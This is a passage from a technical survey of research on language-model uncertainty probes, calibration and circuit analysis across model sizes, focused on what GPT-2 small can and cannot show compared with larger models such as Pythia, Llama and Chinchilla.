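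The test was also easier than real use because it left out the cases between the two labels. When the researchers included these cases and divided all tokens at 1 bit, the AUROC for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from 0.93 to 0.83. They then trained a linear model to predict the large model's entropy on text with its natural mix of tokens. Of the tokens it predicted to be below 1 bit, 69% were. But it found only 2% of all tokens below 1 bit, so a system that used it to warn readers about possible gaps in the model's knowledge would miss nearly all of them.

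The labels are imperfect because the large model has gaps too. If neither model has learned where Harris served, both make uncertain predictions and the method labels the uncertainty as aleatoric-like. This would be a serious problem in a study that used the largest GPT-2 as the reference for GPT-2 small. The two models share a tokenizer and both fit on a small GPU, but the larger one is weak by current standards, so the method would mislabel uncertainty about many facts. A modern model is a better reference. It doesn't strictly need to share GPT-2's vocabulary, but if it doesn't, a researcher would have to compare the models only where their tokens line up, such as at the ends of words.

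### A test that needs no reference, and its failure on Pythia

The smallest model that Ahdritz and colleagues probed has 1.4 billion parameters, 11 times as many as GPT-2 small. They included the smaller Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M in a different test, which needs no labels or training.

This test gives the model a possible answer and measures whether the model then repeats it. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) provides a theoretical reason this could work. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the amount by which further observations would reduce expected loss. If a model learns that Harris served in the Army, it should give the same answer next time, and its expected loss falls from 0.69 to zero. Learning that one coin toss came up heads should not change its prediction for the next toss, so its expected loss stays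 at 0.69.

For each of the small model's most likely next tokens, the researchers wrote out the prompt followed by that token, added a marker for the start of a new document, and repeated the prompt. They then recorded the lowest entropy that any of these versions produced. A low value means the model readily copied a suggested answer, which the researchers took as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

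The idea worked in an artificial setting, where researchers trained a transformer with roughly 100 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small, on questions made of random bits. Some questions had a fixed answer, and others had a new random answer each time. The model learned to copy a suggested answer only when the question had a fixed answer. A small transformer can therefore learn to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently, at least when the first bit of every question shows which kind it is.

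On real text, the test worked moderately well for LLaMA 7B, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy. It failed on Pythia. With Pythia-12B as the reference, the test scored 0.54 for the 70M model and 0.53 for the 410M model, below the 0.60 and 0.59 for entropy. Pythia models of every size tended to copy whatever came before, so size doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers suspect the document markers, because LLaMA has separate markers for the start and end of a document, while Pythia has only one for the end. Removing the marker from the LLaMA test lowered its AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56.

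GPT-2 also has only an end-of-text marker, so the test may fail on it for the same reason. That failure would not show that GPT-2 small lacks information about its own uncertainty. The study included no probes trained on the 70M and 410M models, and Pythia-1.4B also failed the copying test even though a probe on its hidden states scored 0.87.

### Ensembles against probes

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* compares both approaches. For each family, the researchers chose a stronger reference model, such as Qwen2.5-72B for the Qwen pairs. At each token, they measured the divergence between the reference's prediction and the smaller models' predictions. They then tried to predict this divergence from ensemble spread, from one model's entropy, or with a linear probe adapted from Ahdritz and colleagues. The table shows the R² for the largest size tested in each family.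 A negative R² means the method did worse than always predicting the average divergence.

| Largest size tested | Ensemble spread | Entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410M | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| DataDecide C4, 598M | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Qwen, 14B | 0.54 | 0.10 | −1.35 |
| Delphi, 9.7B | 0.35 | 0.12 | −1.59 |

Spread did best in all four families, but the comparison put the probe at a disadvantage. The probe had only 1,152 training examples, while the Wikipedia data in the 2024 study contained about 18.5 million tokens before filtering. The hidden states of the 14B Qwen model have 5,120 dimensions, so the probe had more weights than examples, while the formulas for spread and entropy had only two parameters to fit. R² also penalizes a probe that ranks contexts correctly but gets the scale wrong, which AUROC does not. The results show that spread is the better choice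 when reference labels are scarce, but they don't show that hidden states contain less information.

Among the character-level models, which had up to 51 million parameters, entropy predicted the divergence better than spread at every size. Spread was the better predictor for Pythia-410M, and GPT-2 small falls between those models and Pythia-410M in size. The character-level models also processed different text, one byte at a time, so size may not be the only reason for the reversal. Still, if an ensemble of GPT-2 small models did no better than one model's entropy, that would not show that ensembles are useless for larger models.

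## Knowing whether an answer will be right

Ensemble spread describes one token at a time, but people who ask a language model a question usually want to know whether the whole answer is right. Researchers have tested several ways of predicting this, mostly on models with at least a billion parameters. GPT-2 small is a poor subject for this work because it gets so few answers right.

### Wording and meaning

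A model can be unsure how to word an answer without being unsure of the answer itself. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The three answers start with different tokens, so the entropy of the first token is 0.94 nats. But two of them mean the same thing, so the model gives 90% of its probability to one answer. The entropy over meanings is only

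−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33

Answer-level uncertainty is uncertainty between answers that differ in meaning, not just in wording. Kuhn and colleagues call the entropy over these meanings semantic entropy.

To estimate it, they sample ten answers to each question. A second language model then groups two answers together if each implies the other, given the question. They add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy across groups. When they checked 300 of the second model's judgements by hand, 93% were right for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 96% for CoQA, whose questions are about a supplied passage.

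The tests used OPT models with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. At 30B, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the different meanings among the ten answers gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model averaged 1.9 different answers to questions it got right and 3.9 to those it got wrong.

Semantic entropy's advantage over ordinary entropy grew with model size. If this trend extends to smaller models, a comparison on GPT-2 small might find no advantage, and a researcher could wrongly dismiss a method that works well at 30B. Such a failure would be weak evidence against the method, because the smallest model in the study is 22 times the size of GPT-2 small. The set-up is also odd at this size, because the model that compares the answers is larger than GPT-2 small. For one-word answers, simple string matching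 would be enough.

Like next-token entropy, semantic entropy can't catch a consistent mistake, because it is zero whenever all ten answers mean the same thing.

### Too few right answers

Training a probe to predict whether an answer will be right requires examples of both right and wrong answers. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, asked GPT-2 small 500 TriviaQA questions. The model got about 12% right, which leaves around 60 right answers to divide between training and testing.

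When a model gets most questions wrong, accuracy is a misleading score for a probe that predicts whether its answers are right. Suppose a model answers 60 of 500 questions correctly. A probe that always predicts "wrong" is 88% accurate. A second probe predicts "right" for 80 questions and is correct on 30 of them, which makes it only 84% accurate overall, even though it identifies half of the model's correct answers and the first probe identifies none.

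| | Always "wrong" | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers identified | 0 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Wrong answers identified | 440 of 440 | 390 of 440 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 84% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The second probe is less accurate but far more useful. When it predicts "right", the chance that the answer really is right rises from 12% to 38%. (The AUROC here counts ties as half, since each probe gives only two possible scores.)

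Roy and colleagues report AUROC for seven models. They compare probes with a simpler score they call confidence, which is based on the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer.

| Model | Best probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.705 | 0.730 |
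| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

The paper concludes that models below 400 million parameters have no reliable signal of this kind in their hidden states. Its figures don't support that for GPT-2 small, whose probe scored slightly higher than those of both 7B models, but they don't show a strong signal either. With about 60 right answers, an AUROC typically varies by 0.03 or 0.04 by chance, and each probe score is inflated because it is the best of five token positions. GPT-2 small probably has a weak signal, but the study is too small to rank the models.

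The probe predicted whether an answer would be right slightly better than the model's confidence did in GPT-2 small, but clearly worse in both 7B models, by 0.10 and 0.08. The ranking of the two methods therefore did not transfer to the 7B models. Confidence also improved more steadily with size than the probes did.

Roy and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the hidden state, at six strengths, to see whether this would correct the model's mistakes. It corrected no wrong answers in any of the seven models. This is hardly surprising in GPT-2 small, since adding a direction can't supply a fact the model never learned. The failure is more interesting in Qwen2.5-7B, which got 61% of the questions right, but the researchers changed only one layer at one token position at a time.

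*From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026), a small study, found that when GPT-2 processed novel combinations it lacked the knowledge to handle, its hidden states stayed more than 99% similar to its normal ones. This doesn't rule out a working probe, because GPT-2's outlier dimensions can make most of its hidden states look alike, and a probe can use small differences in the other dimensions.

The shortage of labels is easy to fix on a small model. At 12% accuracy, a researcher needs about 8,300 questions to collect 1,000 right answers, and GPT-2 small can answer that many short questions quickly even on a modest GPU. The harder problem is that the right answers may come from a particular kind of question. If GPT-2 small does best on questions that ask for a country, because there are few likely countries to guess from, a probe could succeed by recognising those questions. Matching the right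 and wrong examples by question type would reduce this risk, and so would comparing the probe with a classifier given only the words of the question.

Large models have the opposite problem, because they get too few easy questions wrong. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained probes on 1,000 questions that their models answered with over 90% accuracy, then tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama-3.1-8B got only 25% of these right, but its probe was far too confident. The probe's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.494. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would have scored 0.25.

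To make the model get more easy questions wrong, they turned on dropout in its attention layers while collecting the training examples. They then applied the resulting probe to the model with dropout off. The Brier score improved to 0.227, but the AUROC fell from 0.685 to 0.624, so the new probe was less overconfident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This method would not help with GPT-2 small, which already makes plenty of mistakes.

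### Known and forgotten facts

Tamoyan and colleagues approached the label problem differently, using a method that doesn't require the model to give a correct answer. They collected facts about football players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, and turned each one into an unfinished sentence such as "The director of the movie Inception is". They checked how highly the model ranked each token of the true answer. A token counts as known if it is among the model's top 500 predictions, and as forgotten if it is in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary. A fact counts as known if more of its tokens are known than forgotten, and as forgotten if the reverse.

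By this rule, 7,380 facts counted as known to Gemma 2 2B and 7,268 as forgotten. The rule is generous. "Christopher" could be among the top 500 tokens after "The director of the movie Inception is" just because it is a common first name. The model would therefore get many "known" facts wrong if it had to answer.

The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the unfinished sentence, before the model has produced any of the answer. The truth probes of Wu and Wei instead classify complete statements that the model didn't write. The probe can't rely only on how famous the subject is, because for about half of the 3,669 subjects, Gemma 2 2B could recall some facts and had forgotten others.

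| Model | Test AUROC | Test accuracy | Accuracy of always choosing the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.55 | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.84 | 83.1% | 80.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.86 | 82.7% | 74.6% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 79.4% | 67.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.90 | 82.0% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 82.9% | 56.4% |

The probe on Pythia-70M learned almost nothing, although accuracy alone would suggest that all six models are about equally good. The probe's 82.2% accuracy is exactly what it would get by labelling every fact as forgotten.

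Tamoyan and colleagues also plot the probe's gain in accuracy over this baseline. The gain rises steadily through the Pythia family, from 0 to 12 percentage points, but above 1.4 billion parameters it rises only because the baseline falls. Larger models knew more of the facts, so the two labels were more balanced and always guessing "forgotten" was right less often. Over the same range, the probe's own accuracy fell slightly and its AUROC hardly changed. The signal is therefore almost absent at 70 million parameters, strong at 1.4 billion, and roughly constant after that.

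The paper concludes that a model must reach a minimum size before the signal appears. But its results table has no models between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, a factor of 20, and GPT-2 small falls inside that gap. The signal could appear suddenly or grow gradually across that range. Roy and colleagues' probes scored 0.58 at 160M, 0.67 at 410M and 0.73 at 1.4B, which hints at gradual growth, though they used a different task and very few right answers. Probing the 160M, 410M and 1B Pythia models would help distinguish these possibilities, and all three are freely available and small enough to probe on a modest GPU.

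The signal also depends on the prompt. The researchers trained the probe for Gemma 2 2B on plain sentences and tested it on altered ones. Accuracy fell from 82% to 79% when they added an unrelated sentence about a cat at the start, to 76% when they put the matching question first, and to 65% when they added a few other facts about the same subject. Researchers who find a weak signal in GPT-2 with one prompt format should therefore try others before attributing the weakness to the model's size.

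### Above one billion parameters

Results differ on how the signal changes with model size. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025) found little gain in larger models. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) found clear gains, as did *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which studied hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact). Hager and colleagues found that larger models did worse.

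| Study | Models | What the probe predicts | Measure | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Llama 1B, 3B, 8B | Whether the answer is right | Accuracy | 67.4%, 68.0%, 68.7% |
| Ashok and May | Llama 3B, 8B, 70B | What the model will do | Accuracy | Better |
| *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* | 25 models, 0.5B to 70B | Whether the model is hallucinating | AUROC | From 0.86–0.91 below 2B to about 0.98 at 70B |
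| Hager and colleagues | Llama 8B, Gemma 12B, Phi-4 14B | Whether the answer is right | Brier score | Worse |

The tasks explain part of the disagreement. Ashok and May mostly predicted behaviour, such as which option a model would choose after reasoning aloud about a multiple-choice question. A probe can do this without any information about which option is correct. When they tried to predict whether the model would choose a wrong option, the probes did little better than chance. The probes' improvement with model size is therefore evidence that larger models' hidden states contain more information about what the models will do, but not about whether they will be right. Multiple-choice questions also make correctness harder to predict, because a lucky guess counts as a right answer.

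Cohen and colleagues predicted whether answers would be correct, but they compared the accuracy of those predictions with a baseline of 50%, which is too low for any dataset on which a model is usually wrong. On the trivia set PopQA, for example, prediction accuracy fell from 86% at 1B to 76% at 8B. This could be simply because the 1B model got more questions wrong, which would make "wrong" a safer prediction. The results also vary a lot between datasets. On school maths problems, prediction accuracy for the three models was 44%, 69% and 58%. The averages in the table, over 16 datasets, are too close together to show a trend, but this measure could easily have hidden a real improvement.

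Hager and colleagues controlled for larger models being right more often by keeping only the 1,436 questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong, so each model had the same accuracy of 54%. On these questions, the Brier score of the ordinary probes got worse from 8B to 12B to 14B, while probes trained with dropout had no consistent trend. However, the three models come from different families, and the selection leaves mostly very easy and very hard questions, as the researchers acknowledge. They had also trained the ordinary probes almost entirely on right answers. Such probes may become more overconfident on larger models, but the result doesn't show that the hidden states contain less information.

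*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty probes under matched conditions and found that labels and prompts also significantly affect how probes behave. The gap in scores between studies supports this. Models below 2 billion parameters scored at least 0.86 in the hallucination study, while the much larger Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.67 in Roy and colleagues' study. No study in the table found nearly as large an effect from model size.

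Larger models may also be easier to probe just because they know more. *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked six instruction-tuned models with 8 to 72 billion parameters for facts such as the year George Washington died, typically 20 times each. The researchers sorted the facts by how much the answers varied, then trained separate probes on different groups to read the true year or location from the hidden states. The more the answers varied, the worse the probes did, with rank correlations between −0.67 and −0.99. GPT-2 small is unsure of most such facts, so probes trained on them should do poorly, even if its hidden states clearly represent the few facts it knows well.

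So differences in tasks, labels and measures could account for most of the disagreement, and a trend found with one set-up may not hold in another. A fair test would compare models of different sizes from one family on the same questions, using AUROC as the measure. The Pythia results on known and forgotten facts come closest, and they show no improvement from 1.4B to 12B. But each model has its own labels, so the same fact may count as known for Pythia-12B and forgotten for Pythia-1.4B.

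### Asking the model

Another approach is to ask the model about its own answer. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues proposed a method called P(True). They sampled several answers from the model, showed it those answers, and asked whether a particular one was true. They used the probability the model gave to "True" as its confidence. They also trained a linear layer to predict from the hidden state whether the model would answer correctly. This method, called P(IK) for "I know", is an early version of the probes described above.

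Their model had 52 billion parameters and wasn't public. When Kuhn and colleagues tried P(True) on OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, it did much worse than semantic entropy. Size may not be the reason, because the OPT models also came from a different developer, and limited computing power restricted the prompts to 10 worked examples instead of 20.

A researcher can run P(True) on GPT-2 small, since it only needs the probability of one token. But the model has to treat the prompt as a request to judge an answer, and a base model this small may just continue the pattern of the examples. A score near 0.5 would show that GPT-2 small can't do the task, though a probe might still find information about correctness in its hidden states.

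### What GPT-2 can't show

Because GPT-2 is a base model, researchers can't use it to study stated confidence, refusals, or how instruction and reasoning training affect calibration. They could fine-tune GPT-2 small to say "I don't know", but they would learn little from it about a 70B model that already gives sensible answers.

Ashok and May used probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether the model would refuse or decline to answer. The probes made a prediction only when their confidence was high enough, which happened for 15% and 44% of the questions in two sets containing unanswerable questions, and for 83% of a set of harmful and harmless requests. Over 90% of these predictions were correct. Low confidence, whether stated by the model or implied by its token probabilities, was much harder to predict. The probes typically made a prediction in only about 4% of these cases, though those predictions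 were usually correct.

The best evidence on how later training affects calibration comes from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025). They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. In this test, a model is well calibrated if its confidence in its most common answer matches how often that answer is right.

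Base models are well calibrated on the next token of ordinary text. This doesn't guarantee calibration over whole answers, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain why the one might lead to the other. If a model is 70% confident in its answers to some questions but right only 60% of the time, giving those answers slightly less probability could lower its training loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. However, the model needs some information, before it starts writing, about which answer it is likely to give. That is plausible for a simple factual question, but usually not for a maths problem that takes ten steps.

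More than 650 experiments tested this on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Base models that answered immediately were nearly always well calibrated, and size made little difference. If this extends to GPT-2 small, the model should have low confidence in most of its answers, because most of them will be wrong. The smallest model tested is about four times the size of GPT-2 small, but this is one answer-level question that a researcher could reasonably study on the smaller model. The method doesn't use a probe, so it needs no training labels.

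Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. The researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B to find out which kind of training was responsible. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour responses that raters prefer. This fits the theory, because direct preference optimization, unlike the other two kinds of training, doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

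Reasoning step by step also harmed calibration on maths, even in base models, but it did so by making them underconfident. On school maths problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often made up much less than 100% of the samples. For example, a model might reach the right answer in 30 of 50 attempts and make different mistakes in the other 20. Its confidence would be 60%, although that answer was nearly certain to be right.

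Later training doesn't seem to damage the signal that probes read. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, instruction training slightly raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.951 to 0.959. Cohen and colleagues report that instruction training significantly improves correctness probes, but averaged over the 16 datasets, the best probe's accuracy rose from 68.7% to 72.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and stayed at about 72% for Qwen3-14B. They also report an improvement from training with a special "I don't know" token, but by the same average, accuracy for Mistral-7B fell from 68.9% to 67.3%.

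Scarce labels are a problem for probing reasoning models too. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict, before OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b began to answer, whether it would solve a maths problem. On MATH, a large set of competition problems, the probe's score was about 0.85 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On the harder AIME competition, it fell from 0.778 at low effort to 0.568 at medium and 0.286 at high. The model's success rate on AIME, by majority vote over five attempts, rose from 62% to 91% and then 96%, so at high effort a probe had hardly any failures to learn from. GPT-2 small presents a similar problem because it gets hardly any answers right.

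## Circuits and attention heads across sizes and seeds

Two models can answer the same questions correctly and support equally good probes, yet compute the answers differently. To compare how they work, researchers have to trace which components produce those answers in each model.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which models can match. Models can give the same outputs, follow the same steps, hold the same information in their hidden states, or contain individual components that do the same specialised job. Two correct sorting programs, for example, give the same output, but one may keep picking the smallest remaining item while the other inserts each item into its place. GPT-2-sized models often give the same outputs on simple tasks, but few of their neurons match.

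### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences, and it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

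A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The researchers found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that carry out roughly this rule. In the example sentence, the main steps are:

1. At "went", previous-token heads store the information that the token before it was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads attend to "went", which followed the first "John", and supply similar information by another route.
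3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject", here John) attend to the second "John" and bring this information to the end of the sentence.
4. Name-mover heads, also at the final "to", attend to the names earlier in the sentence. The S-inhibition heads have changed their queries, so they attend mostly to "Mary" instead of "John", and they raise the logit of "Mary".

The other two classes are negative name movers and backup name movers. The two negative name movers also attend to the names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging avoids a large loss when the model is wrong. The eight backup name movers do little of the copying until someone ablates the ordinary name movers, and then they take over that role.

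The researchers found these heads by path patching, working backwards from the output. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, none repeated. They then reran the original sentence with one head's output taken from the altered version, letting the change reach the logits directly but not through other heads. If the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" shrank, that head was contributing directly to the answer. They identified the name movers this way. Then they looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued in the same way back to the start of the sentence.

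### How complete the explanation is

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with an average. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit gap. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came closer to the full model's gap, so this test can't show whether a circuit is complete.

The researchers therefore tried a harder test. If a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should do the same damage to both. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for sets that made the results differ most, the circuit's logit gap differed from the model's by as much as 3.09, which is 87% of the original gap. So the model must have other ways of finding the answer that the circuit leaves out. The analysis also explains little of what the MLPs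 do, although the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out.

Redundancy also makes single ablations misleading. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit gap by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with dropout caused this redundancy, so newer models may have fewer backups.

The circuit helps predict the model's mistakes. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the drink raised how often the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors.

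Wang and colleagues also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium. As in GPT-2 small, a few heads had most of the direct effect on the answer, but some of them did not attend to either name. The circuit therefore seems to differ between GPT-2 small and the next larger model, even though they belong to the same family.

### The same steps in larger Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested transfer more thoroughly. They used four tasks that small models can do:

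- choosing the right name, as above
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year
- choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet"

"LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale" measured behaviour in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and looked for circuits in those up to 2.8 billion. Ablating every component in turn would have taken too long, so the study used gradients to estimate how much each connection mattered. It then added connections to the circuit, most important first, until the circuit had at least 80% of the whole model's performance.

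All the models except the smallest ended up about equally good at the tasks. For the name task, the researchers also checked whether the models used the same steps. Starting from the finished circuit in Pythia-160M, they measured how much of each step the known kinds of head accounted for in models up to 2.8B. Name movers and a related kind, copy-suppression heads, accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer. For the earlier steps, the known kinds of head generally accounted for more than 50%.

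This is good evidence that the main steps transfer across a factor of 17 in size. It is weaker evidence that the whole mechanism does, because a score of 50% means that heads that fit none of the known types account for half of the effect. A head also needed to score only 10% on the test for a type to be counted as that type.

Some details did change. Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while larger models did. Copy-suppression heads lower the logits of words the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. In GPT-2 small they lower the logit of the correct name, which hurts performance, but in Pythia they mostly lower the logit of the wrong name, which helps.

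### Heads change jobs and circuits grow

The heads performing the steps were much less stable than the steps themselves. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. When other heads lost their function, new ones took over, and the model's performance barely changed. So a list of head numbers can become outdated while a model is still training, and it is even less likely to apply to another model.

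Larger models also used more components for the same task. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.72 for the name and subject-verb tasks, 0.90 for the years and 0.60 for the pronouns. With six model sizes, only the correlation for years would pass a standard significance test, but all four are positive. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had more heads sharing each role, not more specialised heads. Ablating one head may therefore do less damage in a large model even if the algorithm is unchanged.

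The timing was more regular, with name movers appearing after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of every size, just before or as the models learned the task. Bigger models didn't always learn faster. On the name task, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, and the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the same rate as the 160M model.

These results all come from one model family and from tasks simple enough for a small model. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may be solvable in more ways, so the circuits for those tasks may be less similar across model sizes.

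### Multiple choice in a 70B model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) examines how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, gets from identifying the right answer to a multiple-choice exam question to producing the right letter. The researchers used a large model because small ones couldn't do the task.

| Chinchilla model | Accuracy when scored by letter | Accuracy when scored by answer text |
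|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing would give 25% accuracy. The 7B model could identify some of the correct answers but couldn't match them to their letters, so researchers would have found no circuit for that matching in it.

Three standard methods worked in a 70B-parameter model much as they do in GPT-2 small: calculating each component's direct contribution to the logits, looking at where the attention heads attended, and swapping activations between prompts with different right answers. Of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. Moving the activations of those 45 components from one prompt to another recovered most of the model's accuracy.

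The proposed circuit somewhat resembles the one for names, in that earlier heads direct where later ones attend, and the later ones copy what they attend to. In the proposed circuit, "content gatherer" heads carry information about the right answer's text to the last token. There, this information enters the queries of "correct letter" heads, which attend to the matching letter and raise its logit.

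The methods for finding components scaled better than the explanation of what those components do. The researchers could compress the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads from 128 numbers to 3 with no loss of performance on normal questions. They guessed that these three numbers encoded an item's place in a list, such as "second option", and tested this by relabelling the options. With random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss it should have. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model itself did badly and these heads didn't seem to help. So the heads represent partly a place in a list and partly the specific letters A to D.

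Other small models need not fail as the smaller Chinchilla models did. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the 7B model had seen too few multiple-choice questions in training. Later results support this explanation. In their study of circuit size, He and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct a four-option multiple-choice task, and it preferred the right answer to an alternative 99.6% of the time. Three of its 336 heads were enough to carry the answer. A recent small model can therefore be a better stand-in for a large one than GPT-2 small, at least for tasks that use question formats that were rare in older training data.

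### When a prompt contradicts a fact

Other mechanisms have transferred less well. In 2024, Ortu and colleagues studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the fact and answer "Apple", or copy from the earlier sentence and answer "Google". In *Competition of Mechanisms*, they reported that a few specialised heads largely determine which answer the model gives in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

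Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work and found a problem with the data. Ortu and colleagues said they had kept only prompts for which the model knew the fact. But when Dotsinski and colleagues removed the misleading first sentence, GPT-2 small answered only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts correctly, compared with 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. For almost half of the GPT-2 prompts, there may have been no known fact to compete with the copied word. This could have caused some of the difference between the two models, so it needed checking.

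The researchers rebuilt the datasets, which left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small, and the main findings held in both models. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of factual answers from 4.98% to 46.15%, excluding prompts that got neither answer. These heads (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero) are the ones Wang and colleagues called negative name movers. Here too, they seem to work by suppressing the copied word, which makes the factual answer more likely, rather than by supplying the fact.

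In Llama-3.1-8B the same approach mostly failed. One head strongly favoured the copied word, but support for the fact was spread over many heads. The researchers switched off the copying head and, separately, multiplied the attention of the two most helpful heads by five. Both had only a mild effect, raising the share of factual answers from 15% to 22%.

Size alone can't explain this, because Pythia-6.9B is almost as large as Llama-3.1-8B. Llama may divide the work among more heads, or the method may have missed the important ones. The researchers chose heads with the logit lens, which may be less reliable in some models. In Llama, about half of the final logits for both answers appeared only in the last layer, which the researchers couldn't explain. The evidence that the intervention doesn't work on Llama is therefore stronger than the evidence that Llama has no specialised heads.

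### A circuit can depend on the prompt

Even within GPT-2 small, the effect of the two heads varied a lot between categories of prompt. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of the product names contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Strengthening the two heads made factual answers win more often in those two categories and in a third, internet and telecom companies. In every other category, the copied word still won more often.

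The results also depended on the prompt's wording. Replacing "Redefine" with "Review" lowered the share of factual answers after the intervention from 46% to 31%, while "Validate" raised it to 50%. Turning the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", had a larger effect. GPT-2 small then gave the factual answer about half the time even without the intervention. Adding the intervention raised this share to 94%, but about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts then got neither the factual nor the copied answer, so the intervention blocked copying more than it restored the fact.

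It is worth checking that a circuit transfers to differently worded prompts in GPT-2 small before testing whether it transfers to a 7B model. If it fails on those prompts, a failure in the larger model may have little to do with size.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In few-shot learning, a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", it should answer "slow". Researchers have proposed two kinds of attention head that could make this possible, and which kind matters more depends on the model's size.

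Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mary", an induction head attends to "Smith" and makes it more probable as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads may account for most learning from context. The paper gave strong causal evidence for this in small models without MLPs, but its evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

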